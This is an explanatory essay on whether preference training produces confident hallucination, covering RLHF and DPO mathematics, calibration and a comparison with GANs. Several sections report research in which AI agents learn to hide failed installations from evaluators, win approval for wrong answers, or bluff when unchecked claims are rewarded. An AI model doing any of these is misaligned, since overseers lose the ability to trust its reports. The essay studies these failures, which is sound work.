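# Whether preference optimisation inherently produces hallucination and overconfidence in language models

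## How preference training works, and what the question asks

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through several further stages of training. In one of these, preference optimisation, judges compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Chatbots sometimes state false things confidently, and some researchers blame preference optimisation. Whether they are right depends on how the training works and on what "confident" and "inherently" mean.

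### The stages of training

A base model has learned only to continue text, mostly text from the web. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly gave George W. Bush, but because it had not learned to answer a question and stop, it went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

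The model learns that habit in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or stronger models, write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them by predicting them word by word, with the same loss function as before. If the examples sound confident, the model can learn to sound confident too, before preference training begins.

After fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge says which are better. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, says the method is attractive because judging is far easier than writing, since a person can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the approach at OpenAI with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at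 a time, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs. They used 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last stage. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the comparison data was noisy from the start.

The last two stages make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer. Then they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

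### What the reward model fits

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to output a single number r. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity small, on average, over all the comparisons:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance. With a lead of 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2, 88%. The higher the probability the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice, the smaller the loss.

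Training fits the difference between two answers' scores to the log odds that a judge will prefer one answer to the other. Whether an answer is true affects this difference only to the extent that it affects judges' preferences. No particular score means that an answer is good enough, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

Two answers to the same question might be "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I think the bridge opened in 1932, but I'm not certain". If judges prefer the first in 60 out of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

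### What the optimisation aims at

In the final stage the model in training, which the literature calls the policy, tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the policy π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, usually the model after SFT. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures that movement. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. The coefficient β determines how heavily the divergence is penalised.

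Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. It does something else too. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, an extreme case of mode collapse, and that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

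π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one. Korbak and his co-authors read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The bridge example shows what β does. Say the reference model gives the flat and the hedged version equal probability. With β at 1, the optimal policy chooses the flat version 60% of the time, which is exactly the judges' own split. With β at 0.1, the factor of 1.5 in the odds becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the policy chooses the flat version 98% of the time. A mild leaning among judges has become a near-universal habit in the model. But if the judges had split evenly, the odds between the two versions would have stayed where the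 reference model put them, at any positive β. Nothing in the formula favours assurance as such; the push has to come through r. (Real training only approximates this optimum, and it can go wrong in ways that the formula leaves out.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for the optimum around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

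r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

Z is the rescaling constant. It is very costly to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the comparison loss uses only differences between scores. It therefore cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and no separate reward model:

−log σ(β·log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

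DPO training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new answers as the policy generates them. The two methods can therefore produce different policies even though they have the same optimum in theory.

Few current chatbots have gone through only these stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert helped to write in 2024, uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts. In RLVR, a program checks each answer, so preferences play no part. By 2026, Lambert writes, leading models went through many rounds of training, and several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. A gap between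 a base model and a finished chatbot therefore reflects the whole sequence, and isolating the effect of preference optimisation requires comparing the same model just before and just after that stage.

### Hallucination, doubt and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. The InstructGPT team counted only made-up content in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should keep to the supplied text.

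A false answer is a hallucination only if it is presented as fact. A model that has not learned the birthday can therefore avoid hallucinating by hedging (giving a date but expressing doubt), abstaining ("I don't know"), or giving a vaguer, safer answer, such as a season. None of these requires the model to learn anything more. Likewise, a stage of training that removes hedges produces more hallucinations even if the model's knowledge stays the same. The claim that preference optimisation causes hallucination could therefore mean that it makes false answers more frequent, or that it removes the signs of doubt without changing how often answers are false. These two claims need different evidence.

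Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each held with confidence 0.8: if the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. Their main measure, which most later work shares, is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. Here are ten answers from an imaginary model:

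| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 5/10 × 0.3 + 5/10 × 0.2 = 0.25, which is poor. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but over all ten answers its average confidence (0.75) is close to its accuracy (0.7). ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction, so a high value is not by itself evidence of overconfidence.

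A low ECE can also mislead. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Three things called confidence

Researchers look for a model's confidence in at least three places. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, which an experimenter can read from the network's output without prompting the model for an estimate. Stated confidence is the confidence the model reports when prompted, such as "90%". Tone, the only one of the three that most chatbot users see, is how certain the wording sounds to a reader, from "it may have been" to a bare assertion.

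A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. To quantify hedging, they asked native speakers what range of probability each hedged answer conveyed. The ranges were wide, averaging between 0.22 and 0.29 of the whole scale depending on the language, so a hedge is imprecise even when a model uses it well. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated samples, hedges, and stated numbers. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, made token probability less calibrated and the verbal measures more calibrated, so whether tuning appears to help or harm calibration depends on which measure a researcher uses.

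A model's tone can also be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedging is poorly calibrated by default, and that improving it takes explicit prompting or supervised fine-tuning.

Even token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held fixed the answers of five open models on four datasets and changed only the prompt used when measuring the probabilities. After a bare question, the average token probability was 0.15, and the models looked underconfident, with probability below accuracy, in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. After the prompt that had produced the answers, the average was 0.73, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31 with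 both prompts, against 0.43 for stated confidence. The five models were mostly small, but larger ones, of up to 72 billion parameters, were also sensitive to the prompt. A report that a training stage made a model overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence the experimenters measured, and how.

### Three readings of "inherently"

The claim that preference optimisation inherently produces confident error can mean that optimising any preference signal eventually produces it, whoever the judge is. On this reading, even training on the preferences of an expert who checked every fact would lead to confident error, because the fault lies in training a model to win comparisons.

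A weaker claim is that the fault lies with human judges, who have limited time and knowledge, and who notice a hedge at once but often cannot detect an error. On this reading, preference optimisation only amplifies a human weakness, and the remedy is a judge without it, such as a specialist, a person with search tools or a program that checks answers.

The weakest claim, the current-practice reading, concerns only the datasets and rewards that developers have used so far. On this reading, different choices would have given a different model, even with ordinary people as judges. Lambert stresses that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the effects of the judges' interface into one number. Written instructions also shape the judgements. The InstructGPT team put helpfulness to the user first when it collected training data, and asked its contractors to put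 truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. In mathematics, developers can create preference pairs without relying on human taste by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

We would expect overconfident chatbots under all three readings, so their existence does not show which reading is correct. But a single preference-trained model that remained calibrated would refute the strict form of the any-signal reading. If ordinary raters had supplied its training preferences, it would also count against the human-judge reading.

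The main positions differ over which reading is true. Those who stress the limits of what raters can see defend the human-judge reading. The comparison with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to fool another, would support the any-signal reading if it holds. Those who want to use proper scoring rules to reward models for reporting accurate probabilities accept at most the current-practice reading. Kalai and colleagues argue instead that pretraining produces the errors and that they persist because benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They also credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

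## The case that raters reward confident error

The main argument for blaming preference optimisation starts from the fact that raters can recognise a hedged answer just by reading it, but can recognise a wrong one only if they know the right answer or look it up. Raters who find "I'm not sure" unhelpful can mark it down every time it appears, but they can mark down only the errors they notice. A model that does not know the answer may therefore score higher by guessing confidently than by admitting ignorance.

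DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that confident fabrication is a "structural consequence" of RLHF, because raters prefer comprehensive, polished answers and penalise admissions of uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a chatbot when a package will arrive. The chatbot has no access to shipping data, but it answers that the package should come within three to five business days. DeVilling compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard to whether it is true. (A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it.) On this account, RLHF builds in the same indifference to truth because raters respond to fluency, helpfulness and tone.

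The complaint is about the tone of a model's answers, not its token probabilities. DeVilling points out that even a perfectly calibrated model misleads its users if every answer reads "The answer is X", because they cannot tell which answers to doubt. Evidence that token probabilities stay calibrated after preference training would therefore not refute the argument.

DeVilling presents the paper as conceptual and reports no new measurements, so its claims about raters need support from elsewhere. Others had already made similar claims. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it attributed the chatbot's plausible but wrong answers partly to the lack of any "source of truth" during reinforcement learning. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) suggest that RLHF favours confident answers because annotators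 probably find them more helpful, and add that people struggle to identify wrong ones.

The confident error that this argument is meant to explain is still common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the tested models' wrong answers carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), so training had not removed every sign of doubt.

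### A worked model

A small calculation shows how much depends on the judge's ability to catch errors. Suppose that an answer the judge takes to be right earns 1, an answer the judge sees to be wrong earns −1, and an abstention earns s. The model's best guess is right with probability p, and the judge catches an error with probability d. The judge then sees a wrong answer with probability (1−p)d, and each time this happens the reward drops by 2, from 1 to −1. On average, asserting the guess earns

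1 − 2(1−p)d

Asserting pays better than abstaining when this is more than s, which means when p is above 1 − (1−s)/(2d). With s at 0.3, the threshold moves as follows:

| Share of errors caught (d) | Asserting pays when p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 |
| below 0.35 | 0 (it always pays) |

If a judge catches every error, the model learns to abstain unless it has about a two-in-three chance of being right. If the judge catches half, that threshold falls to one in three. If the judge catches only a fifth, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0.6 on average, twice as much as "I don't know".

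Researchers already use a special case of this reward. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, analyses a scheme with separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, and derives a threshold of 0.5. The formula gives the same threshold when the reward for abstaining is zero and the judge catches every error. If the judge caught only half the errors, the threshold under that scheme would fall to zero.

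The same logic applies to hedges. Suppose a judge deducts 0.1 for a hedge but reduces the penalty for a detected error by 1 if the answer was hedged. If a guess is 70% likely to be right and the judge catches every error, hedging reduces the average penalty by 0.3, well above the 0.1 deduction. If the judge catches only a fifth of errors, hedging reduces the average penalty by 0.06, and the model scores higher without the hedge.

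In the worked model, a right answer earns 2d more than a wrong one on average, so the reward pushes the model towards true answers unless judges catch no errors at all. DeVilling therefore overstates the case in describing RLHF as a landscape in which "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) finds such a push in 15,000 real comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where people favoured the more truthful answer, other things being equal. The argument that raters reward confident error requires only that the reward for truth be too weak to offset the penalty for admitting doubt.

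### How a small advantage becomes a habit

If a model's guess on a question is right half the time and the judge catches a fifth of errors, asserting the guess earns 0.8 and abstaining earns 0.3. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this gap of 0.5 corresponds to judges choosing the assertion in about 62% of comparisons, which is not a strong preference.

Suppose that the reward model cannot distinguish right guesses from wrong ones and gives them all the average score of 0.8. Before preference training, the reference model asserts half the time and abstains half the time. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of asserting by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so after preference training about 99% of replies are assertions. The model's guesses are as accurate as before, but because it now guesses almost every time, the share of its replies that are false rises from 25% to almost 50%.

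If the judge catches every error, the same formula instead favours abstaining. Asserting earns an average of zero, 0.3 less than abstaining, and only about 5% of answers are still assertions.

### What the argument needs

The first requirement is that judges miss many errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) is one of the few papers to measure this directly. Writers produced summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and other people then looked for faults with no time limit. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time, or 45% when they could also read critiques written by a language model. If we use these figures as d in the worked model, the unaided judges would reward every guess, and the judges with critiques would reward guesses that are more than about 22% likely to be right. The figures are only a rough guide to ordinary rating, because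 the difficulty of the flaws makes detection look worse than usual, while the readers' knowing to look for faults makes it look better.

Errors also get past raters in commercial training. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to criticise answers. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. In a separate test, the critics caught more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and took about fifty minutes over a typical example.

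Judges sometimes miss errors they could easily have caught. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when Anthropic collected its early comparisons, it told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, though they could have found this out by clicking. The relevant d is therefore the share of errors that judges catch under their working conditions, which can be low even for facts that are easy to verify.

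Evaluators who miss errors will reward confident error only if they also give unverified answers the benefit of the doubt. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what an AI system has done. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log, but the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If a package is missing from the log, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. When the evaluator is not suspicious enough, the agent learns during training to hide errors. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

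Lang and colleagues' general result concerns cases in which training on such feedback produces a policy that is not truly the best. Compared with the best policy, it must make evaluators overrate its work more, sacrifice real performance to avoid being underrated, or both. The result also covers DPO. They note an exception, which they call unrealistic, in which an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing any of the outcome.

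The worked model shows why. At p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, a judge who knew the language model's record would know that only about 56% of the answers that survive checking are right, and would score each of them 0.11 instead of 1. Once the caught errors are included, asserting would score exactly zero on average, so abstaining would score higher, even though the judge would still miss four errors in five. Raters who have learned how often a model is wrong could therefore reduce the effect without checking more facts. Lang and colleagues also show that too much suspicion can be harmful, with an example in which a very sceptical evaluator teaches the agent to produce long, unwanted logs just to prove that it did the work.

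The argument also assumes that abstaining scores low. If the score for abstaining, s, were 0.9, a judge who caught only a fifth of errors would still teach the model to abstain whenever its chance of being right, p, was below 0.75. Developers could raise s by telling raters to value "I don't know", but then the model may decline too often. Even with s at 0.3 and a judge who caught every error, the model would abstain on questions it would get right 60% of the time. OpenAI reported this problem with ChatGPT in 2022, when training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly.

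Finally, the reward model must inherit the judges' leanings or have similar ones of its own. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a reward model that scored hedged statements far below plain ones. Anthropic's 2022 work includes an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply says "I don't know" and suggests a web search. The other explains the process fluently but gets details wrong, such as giving the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538). Anthropic's reward models scored the false explanation much higher. However, the researchers had written both replies by hand, and the reward models had been trained only on text written by language models, so the example may exaggerate how readily they would make this mistake with ordinary answers. Across the full set of test comparisons that included this example, the reward model scored the better answer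 higher 86% of the time.

### Where checking is easier

If the argument is right, the effect should shrink where judges can detect errors more easily. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* includes a partial test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user's mistake, without access to the internet or other ways of checking facts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This fits the prediction, but it does not test whether raters penalise doubt, because both replies were assertive.

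*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which researchers changed the reward. During training with an imperfect reward, models became better at winning approval for wrong answers. This effect was much smaller when the reward depended on the correct answer.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, removed the human judge. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks the input. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward b with no check, even when the function is buggy. An accepted input receives a reward r, and the model finds one in a fraction p of its attempts. A simple comparison of average rewards predicts that the model will remain honest when p·r is greater than b. One of their code models succeeded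 in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so by this comparison b must be less than 73.5% of r for that model to remain honest.

The researchers tested the prediction in seven conditions, which covered logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run ended with honesty collapsed when the rewards were above the predicted threshold. In six conditions, they also found reward levels at which honesty collapsed in every run with a working checker. The real threshold was sometimes slightly lower than predicted because p can change during training, which the worked model leaves out. In one set of runs just below the predicted threshold, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% because the models had become better at finding proofs. Honesty collapsed in all the control runs, where rewards were random and so did not encourage improvement. In at least one of the logic tasks, the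 researchers could still read the true answer from the internal activity of a model that had stopped giving it.

The mathematics condition reversed the roles by giving "I don't know" the guaranteed reward. When that reward was too high, a model that had been right about 70% of the time when it answered learned to abstain on most problems. The experiments used RLVR, so bluffing requires neither preferences nor raters; rewarding claims without checking them is enough. The same algorithm also kept models honest when the rewards favoured honesty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the optimisation itself is at fault.

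### Whose limits these are

The argument therefore supports the human-judge reading of "inherently" but not the any-signal reading. *The Polite Liar* uses "structural" to describe a structure that includes the raters. DeVilling's remedy is also consistent with the human-judge reading, since it would keep the training algorithm and collect comparisons in which raters reward appropriate doubt and penalise unjustified assertion.

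*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes raters' mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable. It classes two other problems as fundamental: people can be misled, and they have difficulty evaluating hard tasks even with full information and plenty of time. More time and search tools would therefore raise d for a question about a date or a web link, but much less for a long proof or an unfamiliar body of law.

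McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will eventually be unable to judge the most capable models' answers reliably, which would lower d. Such models should also make fewer errors, which would raise p. Both changes increase the expected reward for asserting an answer. The model would be wrong less often, but judges would give it less reason to admit when it still can't answer a question.

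## The comparison with generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, one that makes samples, such as images, and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. GANs produce sharp, realistic images, but some of the detail can be invented. Preference optimisation also trains a model to satisfy a judge. If the two methods share a mechanism, training against any judge, however careful, might produce confident errors.

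### Two networks in competition

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. The generator turns random numbers into a sample. The discriminator receives a generated or real sample and estimates the probability that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Training alternates between the two. In one step, the discriminator's weights change so that it gives real samples higher probabilities and generated ones lower. In the next, the generator's weights change so that its samples get higher probabilities. The cycle then repeats, so the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output. The discriminator D tries to maximise the following quantity and the generator tries to minimise it:

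E[log D(real sample)] + E[log(1 − D(generated sample))]

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator gives a sample x the value

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Here p_data(x) is how common x is in the real data and p_gen(x) is how common it is in the generator's output. A sample that is three times as common in the output as in the data scores 1/4, so the generator is penalised for overproducing even a perfectly realistic sample. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches its optimum only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every sample.

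### The grey pixel

Suppose a network has to fill in one missing pixel of a damaged black-and-white image, and black (0) and white (1) are equally likely given the rest of the image. A network that minimises squared error outputs 0.5, which is grey. Its squared error is 0.25 whichever colour was right. A network that picks black or white at random has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its average is 0.5, twice as high.

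A discriminator reverses this ranking. No real pixel in these images is grey, so the best discriminator gives a grey pixel zero probability of being real. Random black and white pixels have the same distribution as real ones, so it gives them a probability of 1/2, the best any generator can achieve against an ideal discriminator. This training therefore moves the network from grey guesses, which are never far from the true value, to black or white guesses, which are completely wrong half the time. A viewer cannot tell which of these guesses are wrong.

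If we read the pixel's value as the probability that it is white, grey also correctly represents the uncertainty. For a chatbot, grey corresponds to a hedged answer, and a black or white pixel that is wrong corresponds to a confident false statement.

### What realism costs

Blau and Michaeli proved a general version of this result for image restoration in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017). Distortion is the difference between the restored image and the original. Perceptual quality is how closely restored images resemble natural images in general, measured by how often the best possible discriminator can tell the two apart. When the damage has destroyed information, an algorithm can improve both only up to a limit. Near that limit, reducing distortion makes the images easier to recognise as artificial because, as with the pixel, the average of several plausible originals may not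 itself be plausible. At the other extreme, an algorithm could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring the damaged image and returning unrelated natural photographs.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues extended the analysis to hallucination, meaning realistic details that were not in the original, in *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024). They measured uncertainty by the spread of the restoration error for a given damaged image, and proved that perfect perceptual quality requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. The factor is two because a perfectly realistic restoration is a fresh draw from the originals that could have produced the damaged image. The true original is another such draw, so the error combines the variation of both. For the pixel, each draw has a variance of 0.25 and their difference has a variance of 0.5.

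The theorem concerns the spread of errors and does not measure hallucination. Cohen and colleagues link the two by argument and by experiments in which algorithms filled in missing parts of images. The algorithms with higher perceptual quality also invented more.

Neither result depends on how the restorer was trained. The trade-off comes from requiring realistic output when information is missing. Preference optimisation is one way to impose that requirement, and supervised fine-tuning is another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, point out that a model that imitates experts' definite answers may learn to give definite answers on subjects it has no information about. When the model has the information it needs to answer, it can be both accurate and confident.

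### Judging one sample at a time

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, assumed that people judging a model's samples one by one have learned the real distribution P, and that a sample looks better to them the more probable it is under P. By that standard alone, the best model would produce the single most probable sample every time, so Huszár added a term that rewards variety. The result is the KL divergence KL[Q‖P], where Q is the model's distribution.

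KL[Q‖P] is an average over the model's own samples, and it is large when the model often produces things that are rare in the data. Ordinary training on text minimises the opposite direction, KL[P‖Q], which is an average over the data and is large when the model rarely produces things that are common in the data. Both are zero when the model matches the data exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the model cannot achieve an exact match.

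Suppose that the data have two peaks with an almost empty gap between them, and that only two models are available:

| Distribution | Left peak | Gap | Right peak | KL[P‖Q] | KL[Q‖P] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (P) | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Minimising KL[P‖Q] selects the broad model, which covers both peaks but puts a third of its samples in the gap, whereas minimising KL[Q‖P] selects the narrow model, which rarely produces samples in the gap but almost never produces any from the right peak. GANs fall between these extremes. Huszár showed that changing the proportions of real and generated samples given to the discriminator can move them towards either one.

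*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to RLHF. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to things people say, but does much less to stop it from saying things nobody would. If human approval measures how probable an answer is among people, RLHF does the reverse, penalising improbable answers more than the omission of probable ones. Hubinger and colleagues use this to explain mode collapse after RLHF, and suggest the narrowing might even be good for safety.

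That condition may not hold, because raters may prefer an unusually good answer to a typical one. Huszár's assumption that the viewer has learned the real distribution is also doubtful for facts. A rater who does not know someone's birthday will find a false date just as plausible as the true one. Pressure to minimise KL[Q‖P] should therefore remove only the errors that raters can recognise.

A judge that scores samples one at a time also cannot detect properties that belong only to a set. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about mode collapse, where each output can score well even though the collection has lost its variety. Calibration is a property of a set too. A single wrong answer given with 70% confidence does not show that a model is overconfident.

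### Matching the parts

The comparison pairs the parts as follows:

| GAN | Preference training | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Policy | The policy starts as a fluent language model, and a penalty keeps it near that start |
| Discriminator | Reward model | The reward model usually stops learning before the policy's training begins |
| Real samples | Answers that judges preferred | The preferred answers often come from a language model too |
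| Grey pixel | Hedge | People write hedges, and judges can reward them |
| Wrong sharp pixel | Confident false answer | A judge who checks facts can reject the answer |

Discriminators and rewards are linked in both practice and theory. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) trained a text generator by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward. Finn and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that a standard method of learning a reward from demonstrations is equivalent to training a GAN with a particular kind of discriminator, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

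The weakest match is between blur and hedging, because a base model's output is not blurred. If the model gives two dates equal probability, it will state each half the time, like the random black or white pixel, so it needs no discriminator to make its output sharp. Preference training can only remove hedges that the model has already learned to write.

### The target of each kind of training

An ideal GAN reproduces the distribution of its training data. If 60% of the real sentences about a bridge's date are flat statements and 40% are hedged, 60% of the sentences it generates about that date will be flat statements too. When a GAN collapses onto a few outputs, its training has failed.

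The optimum of RLHF is different. In the earlier bridge example, 60% of judges preferred one kind of answer, and the optimal policy gave that kind 98% of the time, even though nothing had gone wrong in training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same contrast, explaining that reinforcement learning rewards a policy for producing high-scoring answers with high probability, whether or not that probability matches the training data.

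The formulas show exactly how the two methods are related. For the ideal discriminator, the log odds that a sample is real are

log p_data(x) − log p_gen(x)

The second term falls as the generator produces x more often. In RLHF, the reward minus the KL penalty, divided by β, gives an answer y the net score

r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) − log π(y)

The last term again falls as the policy π produces y more often. Apart from a constant, the first two terms add up to the logarithm of the optimal policy, which is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) rescaled to sum to 1. *SuperHF* (2023) uses this to rewrite RLHF as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to that optimum. We can therefore think of the policy as a generator whose imaginary "real data" are the reference model's answers, reweighted by how much the judges like them.

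A perfect policy, like a perfect generator, reproduces its target. If the reward favours confident error, the target is full of it and better optimisation reproduces it more faithfully, but a reward that favours admitting ignorance gives a target that does the same. The comparison therefore does not support the any-signal reading of "inherently", on which optimising for any judge leads to confident error.

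A standard GAN has no equivalent of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model in RLHF. Instead, the GAN's discriminator limits overproduction of any one output because it keeps adapting to the generator. A fixed reward model gives an answer the same score however often the policy repeats it, so in RLHF the KL penalty has to limit overproduction.

### When the discriminator stops learning

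The grey pixel example also shows why the discriminator's adaptation matters. Suppose the generator starts by producing only grey, and the discriminator learns that black and white pixels are real and grey ones are not. If the discriminator then stops learning, the generator can output white every time and always pass as real. If it keeps learning, its score for white will soon fall to 1/3, because white is twice as common in the output as in real images. Black, which the generator never produces, will score 1, so the generator will start producing it.

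Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, and called the resulting collapse "the Helvetica scenario". RLHF usually works this way by design. In the standard method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy trains against a finished reward model.

RLHF is therefore more like a GAN whose discriminator has stopped learning than one that is training properly. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) draws this comparison to explain why the preference-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 produced repetitive output. It attributes GAN collapse to a generator that over-optimises against a discriminator that fails to adapt. But the paper is about lost variety, and a model can lose variety without becoming less truthful.

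Developers can also keep updating the reward model. *CoRe* (2026) does this for video generators by repeatedly refitting the reward model to the generator's current samples. It argues that a fixed reward model fails because it was not trained on the unusual outputs that optimisation creates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar methods for language models, including one that trains the reward model and the policy against each other. It warns that the two can still converge on a new, less obvious form of reward hacking.

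### A hedge can pass as real

A discriminator rejects grey pixels because the data contains none. But people do write "I am not sure", so a discriminator trained on human answers has no basis for rejecting that sentence automatically.

One of Blau and Michaeli's experiments closely parallels abstention. They built images out of handwritten digits and blank squares, with about one blank for every ten digits, added noise, and restored each square by choosing the most probable original. As the noise increased, this rule returned more blanks. A blank was uninformative, but blanks also appeared in the original images, so a discriminator would detect a problem only when they became too frequent, at more than about one square in eleven.

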